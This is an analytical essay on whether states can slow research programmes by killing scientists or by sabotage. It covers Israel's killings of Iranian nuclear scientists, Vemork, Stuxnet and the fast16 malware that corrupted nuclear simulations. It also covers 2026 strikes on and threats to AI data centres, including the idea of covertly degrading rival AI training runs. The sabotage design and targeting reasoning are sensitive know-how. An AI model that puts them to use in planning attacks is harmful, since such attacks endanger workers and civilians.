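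The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Their strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hour. On 15 June, Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the war. There is no reliable count of the scientists who died. In *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe*, CNN reporters Salem and Shalev (2026) write of "countless" scientists killed but name only three.

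Two of the three held senior posts at SPND. Hossein Jabal Amelian, its chairman, died in the first wave of strikes, and Ali Fouladvand, its head of research, died about a month later in a strike that killed nine people. The third, Mohammad Reza Kia, was far more junior and had been a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering until 2017. CNN could find little about him beyond a few research papers and his mother's statement that he had died in an attack. *İsrail ordu, İran'da iki bilim adamına suikast düzenledi iddiası*, a Turkish news item from Mynet, describes an unconfirmed report by Israel's Channel 12 that the army had struck two leaders of a secret electromagnetic project and that Israel believed both were dead.

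An unnamed Israeli security source told CNN that the targets ranged from laboratory workers to the factories that supply them, and included "the ranks that could replace them". If the source described the policy accurately, Israel's planners had apparently concluded that killing senior scientists wasn't enough, because Iran could promote others.

### Uranium and centrifuges over the same years

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That isotope makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and usually less than 4% of power station fuel, but a bomb needs about 90%. Most of the enrichment work goes into the early stages, so uranium at 60% needs relatively little more to reach 90%.

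In 2010 Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges installed at its Natanz plant. The Iran Primer cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that a cyberattack destroyed at least 1,000 of them. Four scientists were killed in this period, but the programme still grew, to about 19,000 centrifuges by the time Iran signed an agreement with six world powers in 2015. Under the agreement, Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and accepted a limit of 3.67% on enrichment, which neither the killings nor the cyberattack had achieved.

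President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran went back to enriching beyond the limit. Shortly after Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020, the Iranian parliament passed a law that required the government to enrich to 20%, install more advanced centrifuges and restrict inspections unless it received sanctions relief. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) cites this as evidence that killing a scientist can be followed by a larger programme. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60%, according to IAEA figures in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). Experts told Ynet that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further (*Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026).

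The measurements stop after that. The bombing of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant known to inspectors, except one at Isfahan that Iran had declared only on 12 June. The IAEA planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where it is.

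The IAEA's figures can't prove that killing scientists fails while bombs and treaties work, partly because inspectors tracked uranium, and most of the scientists killed in June 2025 were experts in how to build a weapon. Only two of the eleven on the Israeli list had done theoretical work on centrifuges. Iran's uranium stockpile could have kept growing even if its weapons designers had fallen years behind.

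The effect of the killings is also hard to separate from that of other events. The cyberattack came in the same year as the first killings. Iran had been breaking the 2015 limits before Fakhrizadeh died, and the 2020 law was a response to sanctions as well as to his death, so Agahi is right to say only that it followed the killing. In the two wars, bombs hit institutions as well as people, so if a weapons designer's project stalled, nobody can say whether the cause was his death or the loss of his laboratory or university. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News (*Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*) that strikes had hit at least 11 sites connected with weapons work since 2024. *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026), by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reported an Iranian science ministry official's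 estimate that the recent attacks had damaged 44 scientific and higher education centres, with losses of about $1.9 billion.

The programme's growth may also have prompted the killings. Governments attack a programme when they see it advancing, so growth after a killing may only mean that the programme was already growing. There is no way to know how fast it would have grown if nobody had attacked its scientists.

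Iran may also not have been trying to finish a bomb. Salem and Shalev note that US intelligence agencies found no evidence that it was. Israel, however, claimed that weapons work had "accelerated significantly" in the months before June 2025. If Iran's leaders had chosen to stop just short of a weapon and use that position in negotiations, the killings do little to explain why Iran has no bomb.

### What the scientists knew

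The Institute for Science and International Security makes the most detailed case that the killings of June 2025 did real damage. All eleven scientists on the Israeli list had worked at SPND or had ties to it, and nine were veterans of the Amad Plan, Iran's one known attempt to design a complete weapon. Their average age was 60. Younger physicists could not have gained the same experience afterwards, because Iran had scaled the project down.

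The institute does not think documents can fully replace such people. Iran's weapons work was secret and its managers feared leaks, so probably only a few people knew the latest results and how the parts were meant to fit together. Scholars use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people learn through practice and can't fully write down. Agahi also relies on this idea, but to argue that bombing a laboratory leaves what its staff know intact. But if the important knowledge is in people's heads, killing them looks more effective than bombing buildings. Agahi answers that the dead had already passed on much of what they knew, so the dispute is about how much they had taught and to whom.

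The scientists had certainly taught. Ten of the eleven held university posts, five of them at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. But they could share weapons design with far fewer people than the physics they taught openly.

Iran had also tried to preserve what its scientists knew. The institute quotes minutes of meetings in 2003, when the Amad Plan's managers were deciding how to shrink and hide it. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a physicist whom Israel killed in 2025, wanted his colleagues to document all the work they had done. Alimohammadi, who died in 2010, wanted to gather the scientific records and keep the good staff. These instructions cast some doubt on the idea that only a few people knew the essentials. The institute's claim is about the most recent work, though, and records of that work may never have been written. It infers this from how secretive the programme was. Israel destroyed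 one copy of the archive, but there may be others.

The attacks may also have slowed the programme through fear. Besides making its threats on social media, Israel offered rewards to informants, so an Iranian engineer who joined a secret project would have to worry about his colleagues as well as missiles. Lamson thinks successors may be less willing to take part. Avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, a Bosnian summary of a Telegraph article, reports that after the June war Iran hanged a nuclear scientist, Ruzbeh Vadi, on charges of helping Israel to kill his colleagues, and moved most of the surviving scientists out of their homes. A senior Iranian official told The Telegraph that people with no connection to the nuclear programme had taken over the scientists' teaching. If so, the threat has slowed the training of replacements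 without Israel killing anyone else.

Citrinowicz said that the surviving experts had seen what happened to their colleagues and were still as determined to support the regime. He knows the subject well, but a scientist who is avoiding weapons work has good reason to hide it.

### Successors and motives

Jordan and Whitlark judge that killing individual experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy one on its own. They note that thousands of others may work in Iran's programme. An Iranian official claimed after the June war that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, but the president of Shahid Beheshti University acknowledged that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill. Israeli experts told The Telegraph that each key scientist had at least one deputy.

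SPND lost its founder in 2020 and several senior managers in June 2025, but it still had a chairman and a head of research in February 2026, when attackers killed them both. Iran could evidently keep the posts filled, though that doesn't show whether the new people were as good as the old ones.

Jordan and Whitlark also warn that killings can backfire, since the government may win support for a bigger programme and the public may come to see the dead as martyrs. Iran has encouraged this view. In 2014 a museum in Tehran displayed the wrecked cars in which four scientists had died, and Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) commemorated the scientists and academics killed in both wars. The crowd at Kia's funeral carried him through a town hung with banners calling him a martyr. These commemorations are good evidence of what the Iranian government wants people to feel but weak evidence that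 more students want to build a bomb. Jordan and Whitlark describe the backlash as a risk but have not measured it.

Iranian leaders' desire for a bomb may well have grown. Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, said in July 2026 that the dominant voices in Iran now called nuclear weapons a necessity, but that Iran would not necessarily choose to build them. By then the United States and Israel had bombed Iran in two wars and killed its supreme leader, which gave the government ample reason to want a deterrent. The scientists' deaths probably contributed little to this.

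### The evidence in late 2026

Nicole Grajewski, who studies Iran at Sciences Po in Paris, told CNN in April 2026 that Iran still had enough uranium and technical knowledge to make a simple bomb. She thought it could do so within one to two years if the war stopped, and that the decision was a matter of political will. The design she had in mind is simpler than the one several of the dead had worked on, so their expertise may matter less than the institute assumes. Measuring how much the killings delayed Iran would also require an equally good estimate of how fast it could have moved with those people alive.

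Vilan said in July that Iran kept about 450 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, some surviving centrifuges and the expertise to continue. *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, makes a similar claim about expertise. This agreement between enemies is not strong evidence, because Press TV wants Iran to look unbeaten and Israeli security officials who favour further pressure want the threat to seem ongoing.

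Lamson's assessment is the most cautious and seems about right. He expects Iran to appoint new managers and scientists, but thinks the experience of the dead will be hard to replace and calls the full effect on weapons work unclear. Iran had the material and much of the knowledge before the killings and probably still has both. Attackers can therefore reasonably claim at most a delay of unknown length in weapons work, the one part of the programme that outsiders could never see well.

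Outsiders can now see even less of Iran's programme, as Tobey feared, though the bombing caused this more directly than the killings did. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran has not let them back into any of the nuclear facilities bombed in June 2025. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and in November the IAEA wrote that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons work. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium hadn't moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

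## How have states sabotaged research without attacking scientists?

The campaign against Iran targeted machines as well as people. At about the time of the first killings, a cyberattack on the centrifuges at Natanz used malicious software called Stuxnet.

A government that wants to slow a research programme has good reasons to damage equipment rather than attack staff, the first being that fewer people die. Van Dine (2016) wrote that Stuxnet never put human lives or the environment in danger, though she warned that later attacks of the same kind might. If the government's role comes to light, it also has less to answer for, and the targeted country has no dead scientists to honour as martyrs.

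Sabotage is also easier to deny than a shooting, because machines can break down without anyone's help. According to research cited in Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), secrecy lowers the risk of escalation and of damage to a state's reputation. A saboteur can sometimes hide the act itself, and then the victim looks for the fault in its own designs or staff and has nobody to retaliate against.

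The drawback of disguising sabotage as an ordinary fault is that the damage has to stay fairly small. The owner of a wrecked building, like the owners of the data centres attacked in 2026, knows at once that something has happened and can start rebuilding.

### Heavy water at Vemork

During the Second World War the Allies and the Norwegian resistance attacked German supplies of heavy water, water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. German physicists wanted it for a nuclear reactor because it slows neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium. Such a reactor also makes plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Europe's only large source of heavy water was a hydroelectric and fertiliser works at Vemork, in southern Norway, which Germany had controlled since 1940.

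The first attempt on the plant, in November 1942, failed when two British gliders crashed in Norway before reaching it. Forty-one men died in the crashes or were executed by the Germans afterwards. In February 1943 a small team of Norwegian commandos, trained in Britain, got in and blew up the heavy-water equipment. About 500 kilograms of heavy water drained away, and nobody on either side died. The Germans had the plant working again by about April.

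The commandos wore British uniform and left a submachine gun behind so that the Germans would blame Britain and spare the townspeople from reprisals. The operation depended on secrecy until the explosives went off, but its sponsors wanted the credit afterwards. By the usual definition, that makes it a military raid and hardly a covert action.

Once the plant was running again, the Allies turned to bombing. In November 1943 more than 140 American bombers dropped over 700 bombs on the area, and most missed. More than twenty Norwegian civilians died. The heavy-water equipment was in the basement and largely survived. But the raid convinced the Germans that they could not keep producing heavy water at Vemork, and they decided to ship the remaining stock and equipment to Germany.

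The shipment had to cross a lake by ferry, which Norwegian saboteurs sank in February 1944. The ferry was carrying roughly half a tonne of heavy water, most of it diluted, and all but a few drums were lost. The saboteurs had chosen a Sunday crossing because it would carry fewer passengers, but 18 people still died, 14 of them Norwegian. About eighty people died in the attacks on Vemork and its heavy water, none of them a German nuclear physicist. Sabotage avoided deaths only when it went as well as it did in February 1943.

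How much the Germans lost depends on whether the question is about a reactor or a bomb. The physicist Kurt Diebner, who ran one of the German reactor groups, said after the war that the loss of Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany never got a reactor running. His claim is plausible, because in the last big experiment, at Haigerloch in early 1945, Heisenberg's group had about one and a half tonnes of heavy water and fell short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. A larger supply might have been enough. But Diebner also had a reason to prefer an explanation that didn't involve the physicists' own mistakes.

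A bomb was much further off. By the summer of 1942, several months before the first glider took off, German officials had decided against an industrial effort to build one. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have had to build much bigger ones, extract the plutonium and design a weapon, all while the Allies were bombing its industry. The sabotage may well have stopped Germany from getting a working reactor, but it probably made no difference to whether Germany got a bomb. The Allies didn't know this, so their fear of the project is understandable.

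### Stuxnet at Natanz

Analysts know much more about the effects of Stuxnet, because inspectors were counting Iran's centrifuges before and after the attack. The evidence for who was responsible is weaker than people often assume. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, who also wrote a book on Stuxnet, attributes it to the United States and Israel. The New York Times did the same in 2012, citing unnamed officials. Neither government has formally acknowledged the operation, so it belongs among the cases attributed by journalists and companies. Iran did confirm the attack. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of its Atomic Energy Organization, said in late 2010 that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites over a year earlier, as The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*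 reports.

According to Zero Day, the developers were preparing the operation by November 2005 and tested a version of the malware in the United States in early 2006. President George W. Bush approved the operation after seeing the results, and the malware reached Natanz in autumn 2007. It was meant to do a little damage at a time, so that Iranian engineers could not work out what was wrong, and to slow enrichment long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations.

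The number of installed centrifuges at Natanz peaked at 8,692 in November 2009, and by the following February Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them, a little over a tenth, according to inspectors' reports cited by The Christian Science Monitor. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred that the machines had broken. This model, the IR-1, often broke anyway, and they noted that the plant had been performing poorly for some time, but the losses were higher than they expected. Because the machines were so unreliable, outside analysts had difficulty measuring the damage, and staff at the plant must have had difficulty recognising it.

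The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and his co-authors worked, argued both sides of whether this was a large effect. In a February 2011 report, covered by Dawn, it called the effect "significant" and said the attack had rattled the Iranians. It also suggested that Iran could not easily replace the centrifuges it lost. Iran Times quotes the institute's estimate that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran had deployed 9,000 and broken about 1,000 in routine operation, so losing another 1,000 would have left it with enough material for between 1,000 and 4,000 more. But Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2015, mostly of the same model, so either the estimate was too low or Iran found more material.

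The same report concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The institute thought the limited damage implied that destroying centrifuges with malware was harder than commonly believed. Ivanka Barzashka, who examined the inspectors' data for the RUSI Journal in 2013, thought the evidence of harm was inconclusive and argued that the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

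The New York Times reported in 2012 that internal Obama administration estimates put the delay much higher, at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government doubted this. The administration had continued the operation, so it had some reason to judge it favourably. The estimates also depend on a guess about how fast Iran would otherwise have expanded, which nobody outside Iran could check.

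The two sides are partly measuring different things. One side counts centrifuges. Iran lost a tenth of them and shut down others while looking for the cause, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) says it switched off many more than the 1,000 it lost. The sceptics look at Iran's uranium stockpile, which kept growing. Uranium matters more for a country that might want a bomb, so the sceptics seem closer to the truth. Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's expansion by some months and reduced its uranium production little or not at all.

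Stuxnet may have had two other effects, which are harder to establish. Enrichment at Natanz stopped for a time in November 2010, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was responsible but could not say. The malware's discovery that year may also have done damage. *Zero Day* writes that Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and came to suspect sabotage behind every glitch. That is plausible, but no one has measured it.

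### fast16, the malware that spoiled calculations

Stuxnet broke machines, but an older piece of malware was designed to leave them intact and alter the results of specialised software for high-precision calculations in fields such as engineering and physics. The security firm SentinelOne described it in April 2026 in *fast16*, which dates its core components to 2005. SentinelOne's researchers thought that small, systematic errors could slow a scientific programme, wear down engineered systems over time or even contribute to a catastrophic failure. The designers wanted every computer at a site to give the same wrong answer, so that a victim could not find the fault by repeating the calculation on another of them.

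SentinelOne did not know exactly what the malware was meant to sabotage and asked other researchers for help. The security firm Symantec, whose researchers had also analysed Stuxnet, answered the following month. Symantec's *Fast16* concludes that the malware tampered with simulations of nuclear detonations, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research. The attackers had adapted it to up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that they tracked which versions their targets used over several years.

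#### Who made it, and against whom?

SentinelOne's report judges that a state made fast16 but does not say which. The main clue is that the malware's name appears in files stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and leaked in 2017. The files included a list of other people's malware that NSA operators might find on a computer, so that they could avoid clashing with other states' operations. Next to fast16, someone had written that there was nothing to see and that operators should carry on. Zero Day infers from this that the likely author was the United States, Israel or another US ally. But the note would also fit an operation that the Americans merely knew about and wanted to leave alone. Zero Day reports no admission by any government, and the case for any particular country is still closer to suspicion than attribution.

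The target is somewhat clearer. David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that the timing, the focus on uranium and the access its makers needed all point to Iran, although he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. Zero Day's article says nuclear experts are certain it was Iran. The institute's own analysis, reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran only a "credible target", which fits the evidence better.

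Researchers also disagree about whether fast16 came well before Stuxnet. SentinelOne says it predates Stuxnet by at least five years, which is true only when counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. The Chinese security firm Antiy calls that claim factually wrong in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, and Zero Day regards the two as contemporaries because work on Stuxnet had begun by late 2005. Symantec puts fast16 about two years before Stuxnet became active. The builders of fast16 finished its one surviving copy in August 2005, but nobody knows when they first used it.

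Antiy's larger complaint is that the timing and motives of SentinelOne's publication served American psychological warfare in the Middle East. The timing has a more ordinary explanation. Someone uploaded a copy of the malware to a public database in 2017, a SentinelOne researcher found it in 2019, and he and a colleague worked out its purpose only with help from AI. Publication may still have had the effect Antiy describes. Zero Day itself says the revelations remind Iranian engineers that any part of their programme could be sabotaged.

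#### Did it work?

Nobody has published evidence of what fast16 did to its victims. Albright expects that engineers would have seen their designs apparently failing and kept changing them to fix a problem that did not exist. He thinks this would have wasted time and money and lowered morale, but he doubts that the faulty numbers would have ended up in a real device. Symantec's researchers say that they don't know how users reacted and that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies in the results. They did find that the attackers seem to have extended the sabotage to an older version of the software after a newer one, which would make sense if users had blamed the newer version and gone back to the older one.

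It is also unclear how much research there was to spoil. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. Israeli and German agencies believed that Iran had restarted it in 2005, and Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, mostly as computer simulations. If Iran was the target and US intelligence was right, the malware may have had very little to corrupt, but if Albright is right, the simulations mattered more because Iran was no longer testing designs physically.

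Even a complete record of Iran's simulations might not show what effect fast16 had. Iranian documents that Israel obtained in 2018 show that the weapons programme was already struggling before 2003 with design problems and gaps in knowledge. Engineers with that history had good reason to blame themselves for a disappointing result, which would have helped hide any sabotage and makes its effect very hard to measure. Strategists who propose quietly degrading a rival's AI training runs have no closer precedent than fast16, and its effect is unknown.

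### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer offers an explanation for why operations like these tend to achieve less than their sponsors hope. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, which means secretly getting inside an adversary's system and using it against its owner. Subversion is cheaper and less risky than war, but staying hidden and working through someone else's system takes effort, which limits what the operation can do.

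Maschmeyer describes the limits with three variables. Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control is the attacker's command over the system it has entered and over the effects it produces there. According to Maschmeyer, an attacker who gains in one tends to lose something in the other two. In an article for Lawfare, he explains that attackers need time to learn how an unfamiliar system works before they can manipulate it. A victim that discovers them can shut them out fairly easily by removing the malware and closing the security gaps.

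His test case was Russia's conflict with Ukraine, including five major disruptive cyber operations. He expected it to be a hard test for his theory, because Russia was strong, Ukraine was much weaker and the conflict had gone on for years. He found that the trade-off held and that the operations contributed little to Russia's goals. None of them aimed to slow a research programme, so Natanz and Vemork are a useful check on whether his argument also applies to sabotage of research.

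Stuxnet fits the trade-off between control, speed and intensity well. Its developers had enough control to do small amounts of damage without alerting the operators, but the operation was slow and its effect was limited. About four years passed between the first known preparations and the loss of the 1,000 centrifuges, and nearly nine tenths of the plant's centrifuges survived. Even if the sponsors wanted the damage to be small, they wanted this in order to stay hidden, so the trade-off still applied. The developers eventually lost control as well. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet stayed undetected for three years and came to light only because it had spread to computers outside Natanz and crashed them.

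The design of fast16 suggests the same. It acted only on a narrow class of calculations, and its makers apparently kept adapting it for years. But nobody knows how much harm it did, so it is unclear whether its makers gave up intensity.

Vemork is harder to judge. Ewbank (2025), reviewing Maschmeyer's book *Subversion*, notes that it extends the trade-off to Cold War covert action, so the theory is not limited to computers. But the commandos of February 1943 broke into the plant and blew up part of it rather than manipulating it from within, which isn't really subversion in his sense. The sinking of the ferry is closer, since saboteurs used an ordinary crossing against the people who depended on it, but it fits the theory poorly. They arranged it quickly once they learned of the shipment, and they destroyed nearly all of it. They sacrificed only control, and Norwegian passengers died as a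 result. Maschmeyer claims only a tendency, so one exception doesn't weaken the theory much, but it suggests that saboteurs can escape some of the trade-off if they don't mind being noticed afterwards and accept the deaths of bystanders.

Some analysts doubt that the trade-off is as firm as Maschmeyer thinks. Healey (2022) objected that the verdict of limited usefulness ignores several key factors. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, is slow because it was organised for patient intelligence work, not because the technology requires it. That may be true of many military operations, but it is less convincing for Natanz. The attackers there had to understand a secret foreign plant in detail before they could damage it unnoticed, and a faster chain of command would not have given them that knowledge.

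In his reply to Healey, Maschmeyer (2022) added that cyber operations become less effective, and so less attractive, as the goal becomes more important and urgent. The Allies made a similar choice about sabotage in 1943. They thought they were in a race to build the atomic bomb, and when the Germans repaired Vemork within weeks of a nearly perfect sabotage raid, the Allies bombed the plant. The United States and Israel waited longer in Iran, but in June 2025 they bombed the plant that Stuxnet had failed to stop.

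## Has any state attacked an AI programme yet?

States have already damaged buildings that house AI computing, but they did so with drones and bombs in an open war, and there is little evidence that anyone meant to hold back AI research. Iran has also threatened technology companies and warned their employees to leave their workplaces, and a hacking group that a security firm links to China has tried to spy on American experts in AI policy. There is no good evidence that any of the killings described below was a state's attempt to stop someone's AI research.

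The evidence for that last claim is limited to news reports, fact-checks and official statements, which would miss a killing that passed for an accident. Quiet sabotage is even harder to notice, and nobody publicly explained fast16 for about twenty years. If a government were sabotaging a rival laboratory's training runs today, outsiders might not learn of it for years. The known cases therefore lean heavily towards attacks that nobody tried to hide.

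### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Amazon said the sites had lost power and that it had moved their work elsewhere, according to *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian summary of CNN's reporting.

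RUSI calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, meaning computers that a company rents to anyone. Kahn writes that it is believed to be the first deliberate air attack on data centres in a conflict.

The evidence that Iran carried out the attacks is very strong. Its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of the armed forces that runs the missile and drone campaign, explained them to state media instead of denying them. There is some doubt only about whether Iran hit the Bahrain site deliberately. Iran's Fars News Agency said it did, and Amazon declined to comment on that claim. If RUSI is right that debris did the damage, Fars may have been claiming an accident as a success.

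Fars said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. This is odd because bombing a building is an unusual way to find out what it is used for, although an attacker could perhaps learn something from which services then fail. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces used these particular sites. It suggests other motives, which could all have applied at once: damaging the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, hitting companies that drive the American stock market, and making people feel the effects of the war by leaving them unable to pay for things.

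AWS runs some of the US military's computing, and Kahn writes that this includes some intelligence work done with Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Several news organisations reported that the military had used Claude to identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. But nobody has established that any of this work ran on the Gulf sites, or that the drones interrupted it.

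Even if they did, Iran would have been trying to weaken an enemy that was already bombing it. Israel, by contrast, bombed Osirak to prevent a weapon that did not yet exist. Neither Iran's published explanation nor any of the motives RUSI suggests involves delaying the next generation of American AI. The attack on Amazon shows that a state will bomb the machines AI runs on, but that is different from attacking a research programme.

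The legal argument over the strikes also depends on what the data centres were being used for at the time. Some commentators have called the attacks unlawful because data centres are civilian property. RUSI notes that an army may lawfully attack a site that also does military work if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. But cloud companies do not publish which customers use which building, and customers' work can move between countries, so an attacker can rarely be sure that a site does military work. RUSI adds that even if the Gulf sites had been doing military work, that would not necessarily have justified the harm.

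RUSI expects other states to follow Iran's example. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, told reporters that such attacks would become more common as AI becomes more significant. These forecasts are plausible, since the Gulf strikes needed no new technology and the targets are large and cannot move, but they are based on a single case.

### The data centre at Sharif University

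A strike on Sharif University in Tehran comes closer to an attack on an AI programme. On the night of 5–6 April 2026 it destroyed a data centre where, according to the university, researchers had trained Persian-language models. Supporters of MAIM expect rivals to sabotage training, although a university in a heavily sanctioned country was presumably training much smaller models than they have in mind.

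Nobody reported any deaths. Estimates of the loss differ, and its size depends largely on whether the university kept copies of its models and training data elsewhere. The chips may be the larger problem, because American export controls make it hard for Iran to buy replacements, which an American laboratory could order.

Iran blames the United States and Israel for the damage to its universities and research centres. Iran was at war with both countries and had a strong motive to publicise an attack on a university, but the accusation is plausible because both were bombing Iran that spring.

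The reason for the strike is much less clear. The university has described what its computers did, but that doesn't show what the attackers thought they were hitting. Press TV's figure of 44 damaged scientific and educational centres is evidence against the AI work having been singled out, because a campaign that wide could easily include an AI data centre. Iranian universities had also employed most of the weapons scientists whom Israel killed in June 2025, so the war's planners had a motive for attacking universities that had nothing to do with language models. The attackers may still have chosen the data centre because it held scarce computing power that Iran's armed forces could use, but that would make the strike an attack on compute and not necessarily on AI research.

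Sharif is the first known case of a state destroying a place where researchers trained models. If a document ever shows that the attackers wanted to set back Iranian AI, Sharif will also be the first known case of a state bombing an AI programme because of its AI work.

### Iran's threats to technology companies

Iran's threats have targeted AI more directly than its attacks did. After the strikes on Amazon, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that, according to RUSI, included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Later in March the Guards told employees of American companies across the region to leave the sites immediately. L'Orient Today's *Iran Guards threaten to target US companies in region, urge evacuations* (2026) noted that it was not clear which companies they meant.

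On 31 March the Guards named 18 companies and set a deadline of 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day. According to The Week's *Which are the 18 US companies IRGC threatens to target?* (2026), the statement told the companies to expect the destruction of their units in exchange for each further "terror act" in Iran, and advised employees to leave their workplaces to save their lives. IntelliNews reports that it also urged everyone living within a kilometre to evacuate. President Trump replied that the Iranians "don't have much left to threaten", according to Nation Thailand's *IRGC threatens US firms in the Middle East* (2026), which cites Reuters.

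The Guards justified the threat by calling American computing and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". They presented it as retaliation for the killings of Iranians, who by then included the supreme leader and a number of scientists. Iran accused the companies of helping to kill people and did not claim that they were about to build something dangerous. If the accusation was sincere, the killing of scientists and officials in Iran had already put technology workers elsewhere in the Gulf at greater risk.

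The companies on the list fit that reading only partly. Palantir, which makes software for armed forces, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, are obvious choices for anyone angry about AI in warfare. The list also includes G42, an Emirati AI company, but JPMorgan, Tesla, Boeing and General Electric are on it too, which suggests that the Guards also wanted well-known American names. Amazon, whose buildings Iran had already hit, is missing, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. A government trying to slow the most advanced AI research would be unlikely to leave out OpenAI or Anthropic. The Guards separately threatened Stargate, OpenAI's planned data centre complex in Abu Dhabi, which La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA en cas de reprise* (2026) values at $30 billion.

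The warning to employees may have been genuine, since an army that intends to hit a building with civilians inside is supposed to warn them. It also frightens people who work for the companies, so it resembles the intimidation of engineers in Egypt and Iraq. The Guards probably wanted both effects. But Israel allegedly threatened particular engineers because of what they knew, whereas the Guards addressed everyone who worked for 18 large companies, most of whom have probably never trained a model.

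Iran renewed the threat in the autumn, after the June ceasefire had broken down and the United States had reimposed a naval blockade. In mid-October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities in the region could become targets if fighting resumed. He put their value at over $2 trillion, which La Nouvelle Tribune notes is his own estimate. He repeated the threat in a CNN interview published on 29 November. WSVN's *Iran's top security official vows to inflict 'economic crisis'*, which carries CNN's text, quotes him as saying "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet". He predicted a crash worse than that of 1929.

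Rezaei made the threat conditional on Trump restarting the war. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* notes that he named no site and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack. He was threatening AI data centres to make a war more expensive for the other side. This differs from the deterrence MAIM describes, because Rezaei showed no sign of caring whether America builds advanced AI, as long as it does not bomb Iran.

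CNN consulted about six analysts who, according to Știrile ProTV, thought wide and sustained attacks would seriously damage Gulf economies but not cause a collapse in the United States. The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council have around 115 data centres. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* reports that the International Energy Agency expects the United States to have about half of the world data centre market by 2030. Rezaei's prediction therefore looks like bluster, but the threat to buildings in the Gulf is believable because Iran has attacked buildings there before.

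Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, thinks people should take Rezaei seriously. *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉* (Wen 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites his argument that the warning was also meant to make Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha talk Washington out of another attack. Krieg expects the threat to change the cost and location of AI investment in the Gulf without ending the Gulf states' ambitions. The evidence so far supports his view. According to the same article, Microsoft promised in September 2026, half a year after the drones hit Amazon, to spend more than $10 billion on AI infrastructure in the Middle East by 2030, while Reuters reported that the UAE was considering splitting its planned large campus into several smaller sites.

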